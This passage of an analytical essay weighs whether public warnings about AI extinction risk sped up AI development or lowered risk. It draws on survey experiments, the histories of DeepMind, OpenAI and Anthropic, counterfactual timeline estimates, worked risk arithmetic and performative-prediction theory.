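| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | Not used | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not used | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
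| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not used | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not used | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31 and no longer significant after the correction. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction theory, and it disappeared in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

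This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about distraction in politics, because a survey respondent can worry more about everything at once, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive chatbots, also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

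Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

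Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and they wanted to know what to say, so they had little reason to favour one theme. But their method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that a message about extinction has no effect. It also measures only what people say they would do. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the famous statements of 2023, while searches about regulating AI rose only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide.

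A longer argument might persuade people better than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk was 70% among 89 attendees after a talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. But people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Eleven months after the message test, Coxon's resignation post warning of extinction reached more people than any earlier warning of its kind. More than 100 million people or accounts viewed it within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had drawn about a million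 in two days.

Hubinger helped Coxon by supporting him in public, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, helped by calling his account "broadly accurate." The public mood had also changed. Lichtenberg points out that in February and March 2026, most Americans had turned against new data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI needs. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building them quickly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Other polls found that more than 70% opposed a data centre in their own area. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections.

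So Coxon's success doesn't contradict the message test. People who were already angry about their bills and afraid for their jobs had a reason to listen to someone who said AI companies were reckless. Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade: people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it because they find it plausible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore poor evidence of whether Coxon was right, or even of how many people he convinced.

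Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. They may have been responding to Coxon's argument or to the number of voters reading it. Their public statements aren't enough to separate the two explanations, but an experiment that randomly assigned different messages to legislators could do so.

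### What feeds development and what feeds regulation

Investors fund development quickly. Anthropic had its $81.3 billion within days, and according to Dina, Amodei had just called computing power "the deepest business dilemma". Most of the buyers were probably paying for expected revenue, so only an unknown part of that sum can be attributed to the warnings. Recruits also contribute to development, though some do safety research or later become insiders whom the public believes.

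Public worry mostly adds to pressure for regulation, but slowly, and voters choose which worries to act on. A lab can't warn investors without the public hearing it too. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* observes that the founders now seem baffled when the public believes their warnings.

The strongest public restraint on AI labs so far may be local opposition to data centres. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict new data centres that summer. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that computer chips and data centres were the best place to intervene, because labs can't race without them. People who only wanted lower electricity bills may therefore have slowed the labs more than those who signed statements about extinction, unless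 the developers build somewhere else.

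## How much later would the labs have come without the warnings?

Even if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owed their existence to warnings about superintelligence, the warnings might not have brought AGI much closer. Other founders could have started similar labs a little later, or Google could have produced today's AI after some delay without any of the three. People often treat three questions as one: whether these labs would have existed, whether others would have replaced them, and how much later today's capabilities would have come. The evidence about the foundings mostly helps answer the first. The third matters most for the risk of catastrophe and is the hardest to answer.

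Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, among people who knew or had worked with the founders. They knew the history well but had hardly any data, and many had strong feelings about their own part in the events.

### The case for a large effect

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. In March 2023 he explained in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* why it was closing a Berkeley office it had provided for people working on AI risk. He wrote that the community worried about AI had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding the three labs, and that this seemed to have had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". In his experience, people who learned about the danger of AGI raced towards it faster instead of becoming more hesitant.

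Habryka's argument depends on how few people took AGI seriously in the years around DeepMind's founding. People worried about AGI were a tiny share of AI researchers but a large share of those who thought it was possible and worth aiming for. He believed they were responsible for a very substantial fraction of later progress, perhaps because thinking about AGI all day makes people better at building it. He allowed that they might just be cleverer or more open to odd ideas, in which case some of them would have done well in AI without any warnings.

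OpenAI is the best example of a lab that did something its rivals wouldn't have done. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence." Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much language models improve from size alone, and fell behind for a while. OpenAI had bet on size, and in 2020 it released GPT-3, more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2.

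OpenAI then made its models much more useful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017. Habryka guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models and so caused a huge increase in investment. If he is right, some of the acceleration came from safety research.

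### The case for a small one

A commenter under Habryka's post replied that most causes of AI progress had nothing to do with people who worried about AI. Video game sales would still have funded better graphics chips, which also suit neural networks. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, until someone had results to show investors. The commenter had tinkered with fringe AI for fun before turning to safety, and expected many others would have noticed what was possible. Someone else listed researchers who would have worked on AI if LessWrong had never existed, including Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Hassabis.

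The history of deep learning supports this. Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky started the boom in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on two gaming graphics cards. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Warnings neither motivated Hinton nor stopped him. When Bostrom asked him why he continued despite expecting governments to misuse AI, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet," according to a passage from Mallaby's book in *Book review*.

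Other companies were also building bigger language models before GPT-3 appeared. Google had one with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by late 2019, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion by February 2020, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. But OpenAI had published its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in early 2019, so both companies were partly following it, and their models don't clearly show what would have happened without OpenAI.

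The same problem affects a popular argument about ChatGPT. The AI researcher Andrew Critch defended OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), and a commenter on the post guessed that Google and others had been only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. Even if that is right, Google could have been more than six months behind if OpenAI had never shown that large models worked.

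Commercial value doesn't guarantee a prompt replacement either. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many valuable technologies that people developed slowly or not at all, such as nuclear energy and human cloning. The most useful example here is penicillin, which nobody was trying to suppress. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. So a gap of ten years is possible even when a technology's value is obvious in hindsight. Once serious work began, however, mass production took only about five years, and AI might also have developed quickly after a late start.

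### Why a head start shrinks

Suppose that a certain AI system needs both a working method and enough affordable computing power, and that a lab takes eight years to develop the method. Worried founders start a lab in 2015 and have the method by 2023. Without them, somebody else starts one in 2020 and has it by 2028. The computing power becomes affordable in 2027 in both cases. The system arrives at the later of the two dates:

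With the early lab: the later of 2023 and 2027 = 2027

Without it: the later of 2028 and 2027 = 2028

The lab came five years sooner, but the system came only one year sooner, because the early lab spent four years waiting for cheaper chips. The system would have come the full five years sooner if the computing power had been affordable by 2023, and no sooner at all if it had become affordable only in 2028 or later. Similarly, founding a lab two years earlier brings AGI two years nearer only if nothing else delays it.

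The weak point in this reasoning is that it fixes the date when enough computing power becomes affordable. That date depends on how much a lab will spend, and people who believe in AGI spend more. If the price of computing halves every two years, a lab that doubles its budget can train the same system two years sooner, and one that spends ten times as much can train it 6.6 years sooner. In the example, doubling the early lab's budget moves its date from 2027 to 2025, and the acceleration grows from one year to three. The assumption of a larger budget isn't far-fetched, since Sutskever wanted a much larger computing cluster in 2017. The warnings may have mattered more because they made labs willing to pay for training runs that other people thought were silly than because they made labs start early.

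Some people have made the opposite mistake and assumed that an early advance must grow in importance. Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, argued in early 2023 that small steps compound, so a slight acceleration now could bring catastrophe much closer. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, pointed out that ordinary exponential growth doesn't behave like that. Let capability at time t be C₀e^(kt), and let a discovery suddenly multiply it by m. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by:

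ln(m) / k

If capability doubles every year, a 10% jump saves about seven weeks, whether the milestone is one year away or twenty. Shah's advice was to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. The answer is the acceleration, and compounding adds nothing to it. (An advance that also attracts new money raises k, and then the gain does grow. Conjecture's researchers were worried about this too.)

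Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, thought an early gain in AI progress would usually shrink over time. He suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring AGI only half a year closer, because chip production, training new researchers and building products would still take time. Preliminary work at the research group AI Impacts gave this view little support, since big advances in past technologies didn't seem to slow the progress that followed.

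### Estimates in years

People have estimated the size of the acceleration, mostly in passing. The first row of the table comes from the discussion under Critch's post, and the next three from the discussion under Habryka's. All four date from 2023.

| Estimate | What it measures | How the person arrived at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 7 years | How much later something like ChatGPT would have come without OpenAI | By eye, from how few organisations could or would have made OpenAI's bets on size and RLHF |
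| About 5 years | Average speed-up from the community around LessWrong | No method given |
| 3% chance of more than 10 years | The same | Personal judgement |
| Less than 4 years | How much later AGI would come if the community had given AI research a ten-year head start | Better chips would be waiting, so a late starter would catch up quickly |
| Half a year for each year | Effect on AGI of making AI look a year more advanced | Christiano's judgement of what else sets the pace |

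The estimates measure different things, and none comes from a dataset or calculation that others could check. The person who gave the first estimate said they were not very confident in it and asked for better ones. Another participant was surprised to see a figure as low as five years because they had thought people's estimates were 10 to 40 years.

A speed-up of one to five years seems more likely than either no effect or one of more than a decade. The warnings would have had no effect only if Google had bet on size as early as OpenAI did, although the leaders of Google's own AGI lab thought little of the approach. An effect of more than a decade would require that nobody made that bet for ten years, even as computing became about 32 times cheaper (again assuming that its price halves every two years). The estimate of one to five years is a judgement about plausibility, and new evidence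 about Google's plans in 2018 and 2019 could change it a good deal.

### Was a race bound to happen?

The warnings also affected how many labs there were. Hassabis had hoped for a single careful project, but OpenAI's founding ended that hope. Mallaby writes that DeepMind invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. They then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. Without OpenAI, the same capabilities might have come at a similar date, with less racing between labs.

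Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, but his reviewer was "not convinced". The book contains a remark that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American labs, though the reviewer couldn't tell whether this was Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's. But according to the book, Altman and Musk set off the American race for reasons that seem to have had nothing to do with China. Nuclear treaties also show that countries on worse terms than the United States and China can cooperate.

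The reviewer is right about the order of events, since the 2015 emails are about Google. But a race may have been likely even without China. Dozens of people had the skill to lead a lab, several billionaires could pay for one, and Hassabis's plan depended on all of them staying away or joining him. The race would probably have started eventually without the warnings, though perhaps later and with fewer entrants.

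### Is it safer for AI to come earlier and more gradually?

Critch argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible. These products let people discuss AI as a real thing instead of an abstraction. Governments acted on the warnings only after ChatGPT was released, which supports his argument to some extent.

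The commenter who estimated three to seven years tested this defence by imagining two extreme worlds. In the first, only the price of computing determines when AGI arrives. OpenAI can't change the date, so its early models do only good, because they make the public aware of the danger and give safety researchers something to study. In the second, AGI arrives after a series of discoveries, and OpenAI makes some of them sooner, which brings the date forward. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second. In their view, OpenAI might well be better than 90% of the companies that could have taken its place, but not by enough to make up for the lost years.

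Another participant passed on an objection to crediting OpenAI with the alarm. If OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4, someone else would eventually have frightened the public with a similar product, perhaps with as much time left before AGI. In that case, OpenAI's real contribution was the race. The participant thought this was the right way to frame the question but wasn't sure of the answer, because a slower series of releases might never have shocked anybody.

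Lost years also matter less if nobody could have used them well. According to another commenter, most safety research from before language models rested on wrong assumptions about what AI would be like, so an extra five years of it would have been largely wasted. The useful period starts when researchers can make real progress on safety and ends when AGI arrives. OpenAI lengthened that period if it brought language models forward by more than it brought AGI forward. If language models always come a fixed number of years before AGI, OpenAI only moved the period to an earlier date.

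Christiano calculated that if the world loses one year now but gets half a year back later, when progress would otherwise have been faster, the loss and gain balance if a year near AGI is worth two of today's. He thought safety work done close to a catastrophe would be at least ten times more valuable than most safety work, which favours early progress. He judged that faster progress had been good on balance until around GPT-3 and bad after it, because by 2023 less of the lost time could be recovered.

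*Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage* points out that longer timelines give money, researchers and knowledge more time to grow, and that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply the community by between 1.6 and 3.1. But some of the recent interest in AI safety came from ChatGPT, so the community might not have kept growing that fast without it.

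The labs' defenders argue that starting early made progress more gradual. This argument is strongest if chips determine when AGI arrives, because starting early then spreads the same progress over more years. It is weakest if discoveries determine the date, but that is also the case in which the labs did the most to bring AGI closer. Someone who believes that OpenAI brought AGI five years closer therefore can't easily argue that it gave society more time to adapt.

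### What unworried people would have built

Without the warnings, the labs that replaced these three might have cared less about safety. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and no serious person worried about AGI. Investment starts much later. Cloud companies sell the first large language models as dull infrastructure, and the models take over back-office work in 2025 without any talk of catastrophe. Hardly anyone wants to pay for training on human preferences, because a company can always add a list of banned words afterwards. When firms discover that larger models work better, they spend billions on building them with the chips of 2027 and immediately use them in their own operations. AI arrives later than in reality but improves faster at the end, and by the time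 people see the danger, it is probably too late.

The story isn't evidence, as its author says, but it does correct the common assumption that without the worried labs the world would have been careful and had more time. It makes its case easier by assuming that Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell never became worried either. Hinton's public alarm in 2023 was largely a reaction to what language models could already do, so the technology would probably have caused some of the worry anyway.

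Meta is a better guide, because it is a real lab whose leaders were never part of the community worried about AI catastrophe. It published a policy on extreme risks in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and only after promising to do so alongside other companies at the Seoul summit. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The three labs that scored above Meta all have roots in that community. The order isn't surprising, because the institute campaigns on extreme risk and grades companies partly on how seriously they take it. Without those three labs, though, Meta might not have published such a policy at all.

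Musk's xAI also got a D, although Musk has feared AI for longer than most. So a worried founder isn't enough to make a lab careful. The warnings seem to have had more effect on safety at labs where they also attracted staff who wanted to work on it.

### Regrets and defences

Habryka wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that he "sure would feel better" about a world without any of the three labs, though he was quite uncertain. He feared that much of his own work had been bad for the world, including his part in making LessWrong more respectable. The discussion under the post includes an admission that a huge part of what the offices did was cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. He closed the offices partly because of these doubts and partly because the collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the same community, had badly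 damaged his trust in that community.

Yudkowsky has written that Musk's launch of OpenAI wrecked an early spirit of cooperation and did enormous damage to humanity's chances. He says he advised Musk and Altman against it. That is a reasonable defence for OpenAI, but it doesn't cover DeepMind, whose founder he had introduced to Thiel.

When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it said it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with the lab, especially influence over safety and governance, more than from the research it funded. Karnofsky's board seat offered some of that influence, but he left in 2021, before ChatGPT and the race that followed.

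The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still pays to bring people into the field. Its grantmaker Asya Bergal argues for this in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). She concedes that such work can do harm but expects thoughtful efforts to be very positive. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so she would be unlikely to conclude otherwise. A commenter objected that, counting the founding of the three labs, the work has probably been strongly harmful so far. Habryka partly defended it, replying that anyone who blames the community for the labs must also credit it with decades of public thinking about the danger, which might outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. He still found it "pretty plausible" that the harm was greater.

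New warnings probably speed up AI much less than the old ones did, because investors and engineers no longer need anyone to tell them that AGI is possible. Any remaining effect most likely comes through recruitment. In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported that eight of its former trainees work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. That ratio doesn't show how much each person contributes, and a single recruit can have a large effect, as Amodei did.

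## Can the net effect of risk warnings be estimated?

The net effect of the warnings is the chance of an AI catastrophe with them minus the chance without them, so a positive number means the warnings raised the risk. The net effect depends on how every audience reacts, including founders, investors, officials and voters. Measuring each audience separately and adding up the results would not give the net effect, because the audiences also react to one another.

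Nobody seems to have published an estimate. The guesses in the previous section give the acceleration of AI in years but leave out any good the warnings did, while Habryka and Bergal weighed harm against good without figures. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes in detail how safety researchers at the three labs pushed AI forward. Yet its author isn't confident that this has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning "which I can't do reliably." The author is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power. But if someone's goal is to make catastrophe less likely, judging whether they bring about the opposite still requires an estimate of their net effect.

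### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without warnings. Suppose also that the warnings bring AGI two years nearer and that each lost year adds one percentage point, which raises the risk to 12%. If the warnings also lead to tests, laws and safety research that together remove 15% of that 12% risk, it falls to 10.2%, and the warnings would have done slightly more harm than good.

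If mitigation removes 25% instead, the risk ends at 9% and the warnings helped. They also helped if mitigation removes only 15% but AGI came just one year nearer, because the risk is then 9.35%. Let r be the starting risk, y the number of years lost, a the risk that each lost year adds, and m the share that mitigation removes. Then:

Risk with warnings = (r + ay)(1 − m)

The warnings reduce the risk if m is greater than ay / (r + ay). The table keeps r at 10% and a at one point.

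| Years nearer | Cut needed to break even | Risk after a 15% cut | Risk after a 25% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.35% | 8.25% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 12.75% | 11.25% |

An acceleration of one to five years seemed most likely in the previous section, so in this example mitigation has to remove between a tenth and a third of the risk to offset it. No evidence shows whether the actual cut is closer to 5%, 15% or 25%. Nobody has measured how the institutes and laws changed the chance of a catastrophe. How much risk a lost year adds is just as uncertain. If Critch is right that the early release of fallible products made the world safer, losing some of those years may even have lowered the risk.

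The example also shows why the net effect isn't the sum of the separate effects. Acceleration alone would add 2 percentage points to the risk, and mitigation alone would cut the original 10% by 15%, or 1.5 points. These sum to an increase of 0.5 points, but the net increase is only 0.2 points because mitigation also removes 15% of the risk added by acceleration.

### What stands in the way

A medical trial can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, but there is only one history of AI. Anyone estimating the effect of risk warnings has to imagine a history without them, and the estimate depends on what they remove. *What just happened?* suggests that the team behind ChatGPT probably thought someone else would launch such a product if they didn't. The most likely competitors also employed researchers who were worried about AI and were telling themselves the same thing. Each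 of these labs can honestly say that it made little difference, because the others would have filled the gap, but removing all of them might make a large difference. An estimate of the warnings' effect has to remove every lab that wouldn't have existed without the warnings, and nobody has a full list of those labs.

Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, so people can pick the version that suits them. *What just happened?* describes "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside AI companies, which helped people deceive themselves and others about their motives. Critics of the labs can do this too. For example, someone who has always disliked OpenAI will find it easy to imagine that Google would have been careful if OpenAI had never existed.

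The timing of warnings and investment is weak evidence of whether one caused the other, because AI progress also leads to warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He had thought general AI was decades away and was revising that estimate down, according to Fortune (2026). Warnings and investment would both have grown after 2022 even if no investor had read a warning.

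Belief in AGI can also lead the same person to warn about it and to fund its development. Jaan Tallinn, for example, backed both safety organisations and labs. Salon (2024) said that he had played "a crucial role in sparking and fueling" a race that he feared might soon lead to human extinction. Statisticians would normally adjust for a common cause like this by comparing people who believed in AGI equally strongly but had read different numbers of warnings. Here, that would remove some of the warnings' effect, because Tallinn's belief came partly from reading Yudkowsky.

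The audiences also change one another's behaviour. Sunak justified Britain's safety institute partly by pointing out that the people building AI were worried about it. If warnings helped to found those people's labs, then the acceleration caused part of the mitigation, and a scenario without the acceleration would also lack that part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that the people they supported found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The same donor may therefore have both hastened AI and helped to staff the offices that regulate it.

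Finally, a warning that prevents a disaster can look false afterwards. Before 2000, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail at the new year. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people decided that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been imaginary. They could at least compare countries. Italy started late and did much less, and it also had few problems, though it may have been running software that others had fixed. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, including those that had ignored the warnings, so such a comparison won't be possible.

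Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would hardly help to estimate the warnings' net effect. Suppose AGI arrives without a catastrophe. The chance of that outcome was 91% if the warnings had lowered the risk to 9%, and 89.8% if they had raised it to 10.2%. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should now put the odds that the warnings helped at 1.013 to 1.

### Performative prediction

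In 2020, computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a theory of forecasts that affect their own accuracy. For instance, a traffic app may predict that a road will be clear, and drivers then switch to it and fill it up.

In the theory's notation, θ stands for the settings of a forecasting model and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have seen and acted on its forecasts. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as the same whatever the model predicts. Here they depend on θ, and Risk(θ, D(θ′)) is the average error of a model with settings θ on the data that another model, θ′, brings about. A model θ* is stable if:

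θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*))

A model is stable if the data that arrive after people react to it give its makers no reason to change it. The traffic app would be stable if it predicted moderate traffic on two roads and drivers' reactions then produced moderate traffic on both. *Performative Prediction* compares a stable point to an echo chamber because the data the forecaster gets back agree with the forecast.

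Forecasters can look for a stable model by publishing one, collecting the new data, fitting the model again and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works if the data respond weakly enough to the model, meaning that their sensitivity to it, ε, is below γ/β. Here γ is the least that the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β is the most that its slope changes per unit of change in the data. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by εβ/γ or less. If that ratio is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

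An AI catastrophe happens once or not at all, so a forecaster gets no new data for refitting the model. Nobody knows how sensitive the outcome is to the forecast either.

The theory has a simpler version for a single public forecast. Let f be the published chance of catastrophe and R(f) the true chance after everyone has reacted to it. The forecast is stable if f = R(f). Economists showed in the 1950s that a stable forecast must exist if R has no sudden jumps. Both f and R(f) lie between 0 and 1, so the graph of R is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge. It must therefore touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the true chance.

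But political responses can change suddenly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a case in which no forecast can be right. For example, a government might act only if the published chance of a disaster is above 50%, where the disaster never happens if it acts and always happens if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% would then prevent the disaster, while after a forecast of 20% the government wouldn't act and the disaster would happen.

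A forecaster who could repeat the exercise could solve this problem by publishing 51% half the time and 50% the other half. The disaster would then happen half the time, which nearly matches the average forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always learn accurate random mixtures of this kind, even if R jumps. But they learn from repeated trials, and his limit on their error shrinks only as trials accumulate. For the simplest test of accuracy at 95% confidence, one term in that limit is √(3/n), where n is the number of trials. This term is 0.1 with 300 trials but 1.7 with one, which guarantees nothing because a probability forecast can't be off by more than 1.

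Even a stable forecast wouldn't reveal the net effect. Suppose somebody publishes a 12% chance of catastrophe, and 12% is exactly right. The risk without the forecast might also have been 12%, if nobody reacted to the forecast. It might have been 10%, if the forecast made labs race, or 20%, if it made governments act. The net effect is R(f) − R₀, so calculating it requires both R(f), the risk after the forecast is published, and R₀, the risk if nobody had published anything.

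*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecast f moves the true chance of an event part of the way towards itself, from p to αf + (1 − α)p, where α is the strength of the effect. If p is 10%, α is 0.1 and a worried writer publishes a forecast of 30%, the chance rises to 12%. The writer has made the event more likely but still seems to have exaggerated, because 30% is well above 12%. In this model, the only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 10%, which leaves the chance unchanged.

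Most people who warn about AI are trying to prevent the outcome they predict, much as a doctor predicts heart disease so that the patient will avoid it, rather than to publish a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this kind of prediction. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of their success.

### What each method can reach

The table lists the methods that researchers could use and the part of the net effect that each could measure.

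| Method | What it can reach | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey experiments | What a message does to ordinary people's opinions | Founders, ministers and most later behaviour |
| Event studies | How investors react to surprising news within days or weeks | Slow effects, and labs with no share price |
| Tracing decisions through documents | Whether a warning reached a decision-maker, and how they used it | What they would have done otherwise |
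| Structured expert judgement | Every part of the total | Nothing, but the answers are opinions |
| Bounds | The range in which the total must lie if the limits on the inputs are right | Where in that range it lies |

Of these, only survey experiments solve the problem of the missing comparison. Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines to people at random, so differences between the groups beyond chance must come from the headlines. They also registered 69 hypotheses before collecting data, which limited their freedom to pick the results they liked. But their participants were recruited online and had just read five short texts. The same method can't measure how Bostrom's book affects people who might start an AI lab, because nobody can give it to a random half of them and wait ten years. Surveys without a control group, such as the one at the Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, are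 much weaker evidence. Soares also co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so he was measuring the effect of his own argument.

An event study tests whether prices moved more than usual around a piece of news. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied the share prices of American companies around the release of ChatGPT, using each company's score for managing environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth fell by 2.9 percentage points more than expected, while shares in the highest-scoring fifth rose by about 1. They repeated the test for 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They reasoned that the dismissal raised concerns about safety without changing what investors knew about AI's capabilities. Low-scoring companies did worse again, mainly those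 most exposed to AI.

The dismissal is about the closest thing the stock market has had to a pure safety warning, though it was also news of chaos at an important supplier. But Ceccarelli and Wang deliberately excluded technology companies, and they focused on the risks of data breaches, discrimination and lawsuits. Their results suggest that investors penalize companies that are careless about the risks of using AI, but don't show whether fear raises or lowers funding for AI labs.

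Bond prices have an odder limitation. A government bond is worthless to its owner if AI kills everyone, and also if AI makes everything so plentiful that nobody needs money. Andrews and Farboodi treat both as an "extreme outcome". In their simplest model, the fall in yields around an average model release would fit a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of such an outcome, but it can't tell extinction from paradise. (It would also fit slightly lower expectations of economic growth.)

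The most suggestive market event so far followed a story about job losses. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on Sunday 22 February 2026. The story is set in 2028, after AI agents have replaced vast numbers of office workers. Unemployment is above 10% and the stock market has fallen 38%, according to Fortune (2026). Share prices fell the week it was published. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction." If so, forecasting a market fall helped to cause a small one. That is plausible, since investors had time to read the story before the markets opened. But the evidence comes from a single week, and investors were already nervous about AI.

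Altman's emails of 2015 and Sunak's speech of 2023 show that both men had a warning in mind when they acted, and theirs were probably the reactions that mattered most. But even people who were there disagree about how much a particular step mattered. Paul Christiano thinks that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, the training method he helped to develop. *What just happened?*, whose author also worked at OpenAI and has read the same papers, finds that very suspect. It cites an OpenAI test in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times its size.

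Documents are also biased towards people who acted on the warnings by entering AI. Someone who read Bostrom and was too frightened to start an AI company left no emails for a court to publish, and neither did a researcher who chose another field. Historians can hardly count the people whom the warnings deterred, so studying the founders whom they attracted probably exaggerates how much the warnings accelerated AI development. The size of the exaggeration is unknown, but so few able people were willing to start an AI lab in 2010 that a few refusals could have mattered.

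Experts can estimate any part of the total, but the wording of the question matters. If they were asked how likely a catastrophe is "given" loud warnings, their answers would partly reflect the danger itself and not just the effect of the warnings, because people warn more loudly when the danger is greater. It is better to split the question, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* recommends forecasting the outcome for each possible reaction. Each question then has a single right answer, provided the forecast can influence the outcome only through the reaction. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, also calls for forecasters to state the assumptions behind each scenario, since a single number can hide disagreement.

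Experts might put the risk of catastrophe at 14% if labs race and 6% if they slow down. If they also think that warnings raised the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 30%, they would estimate that warnings lowered the risk by 0.8 percentage points, a tenth of the 8-point difference. Separating these estimates makes disagreements easier to find, since two experts may agree about the danger of racing and differ only on whether anyone would have slowed down without being warned. But the 20% is hard to estimate because nobody has observed what would have happened without warnings.

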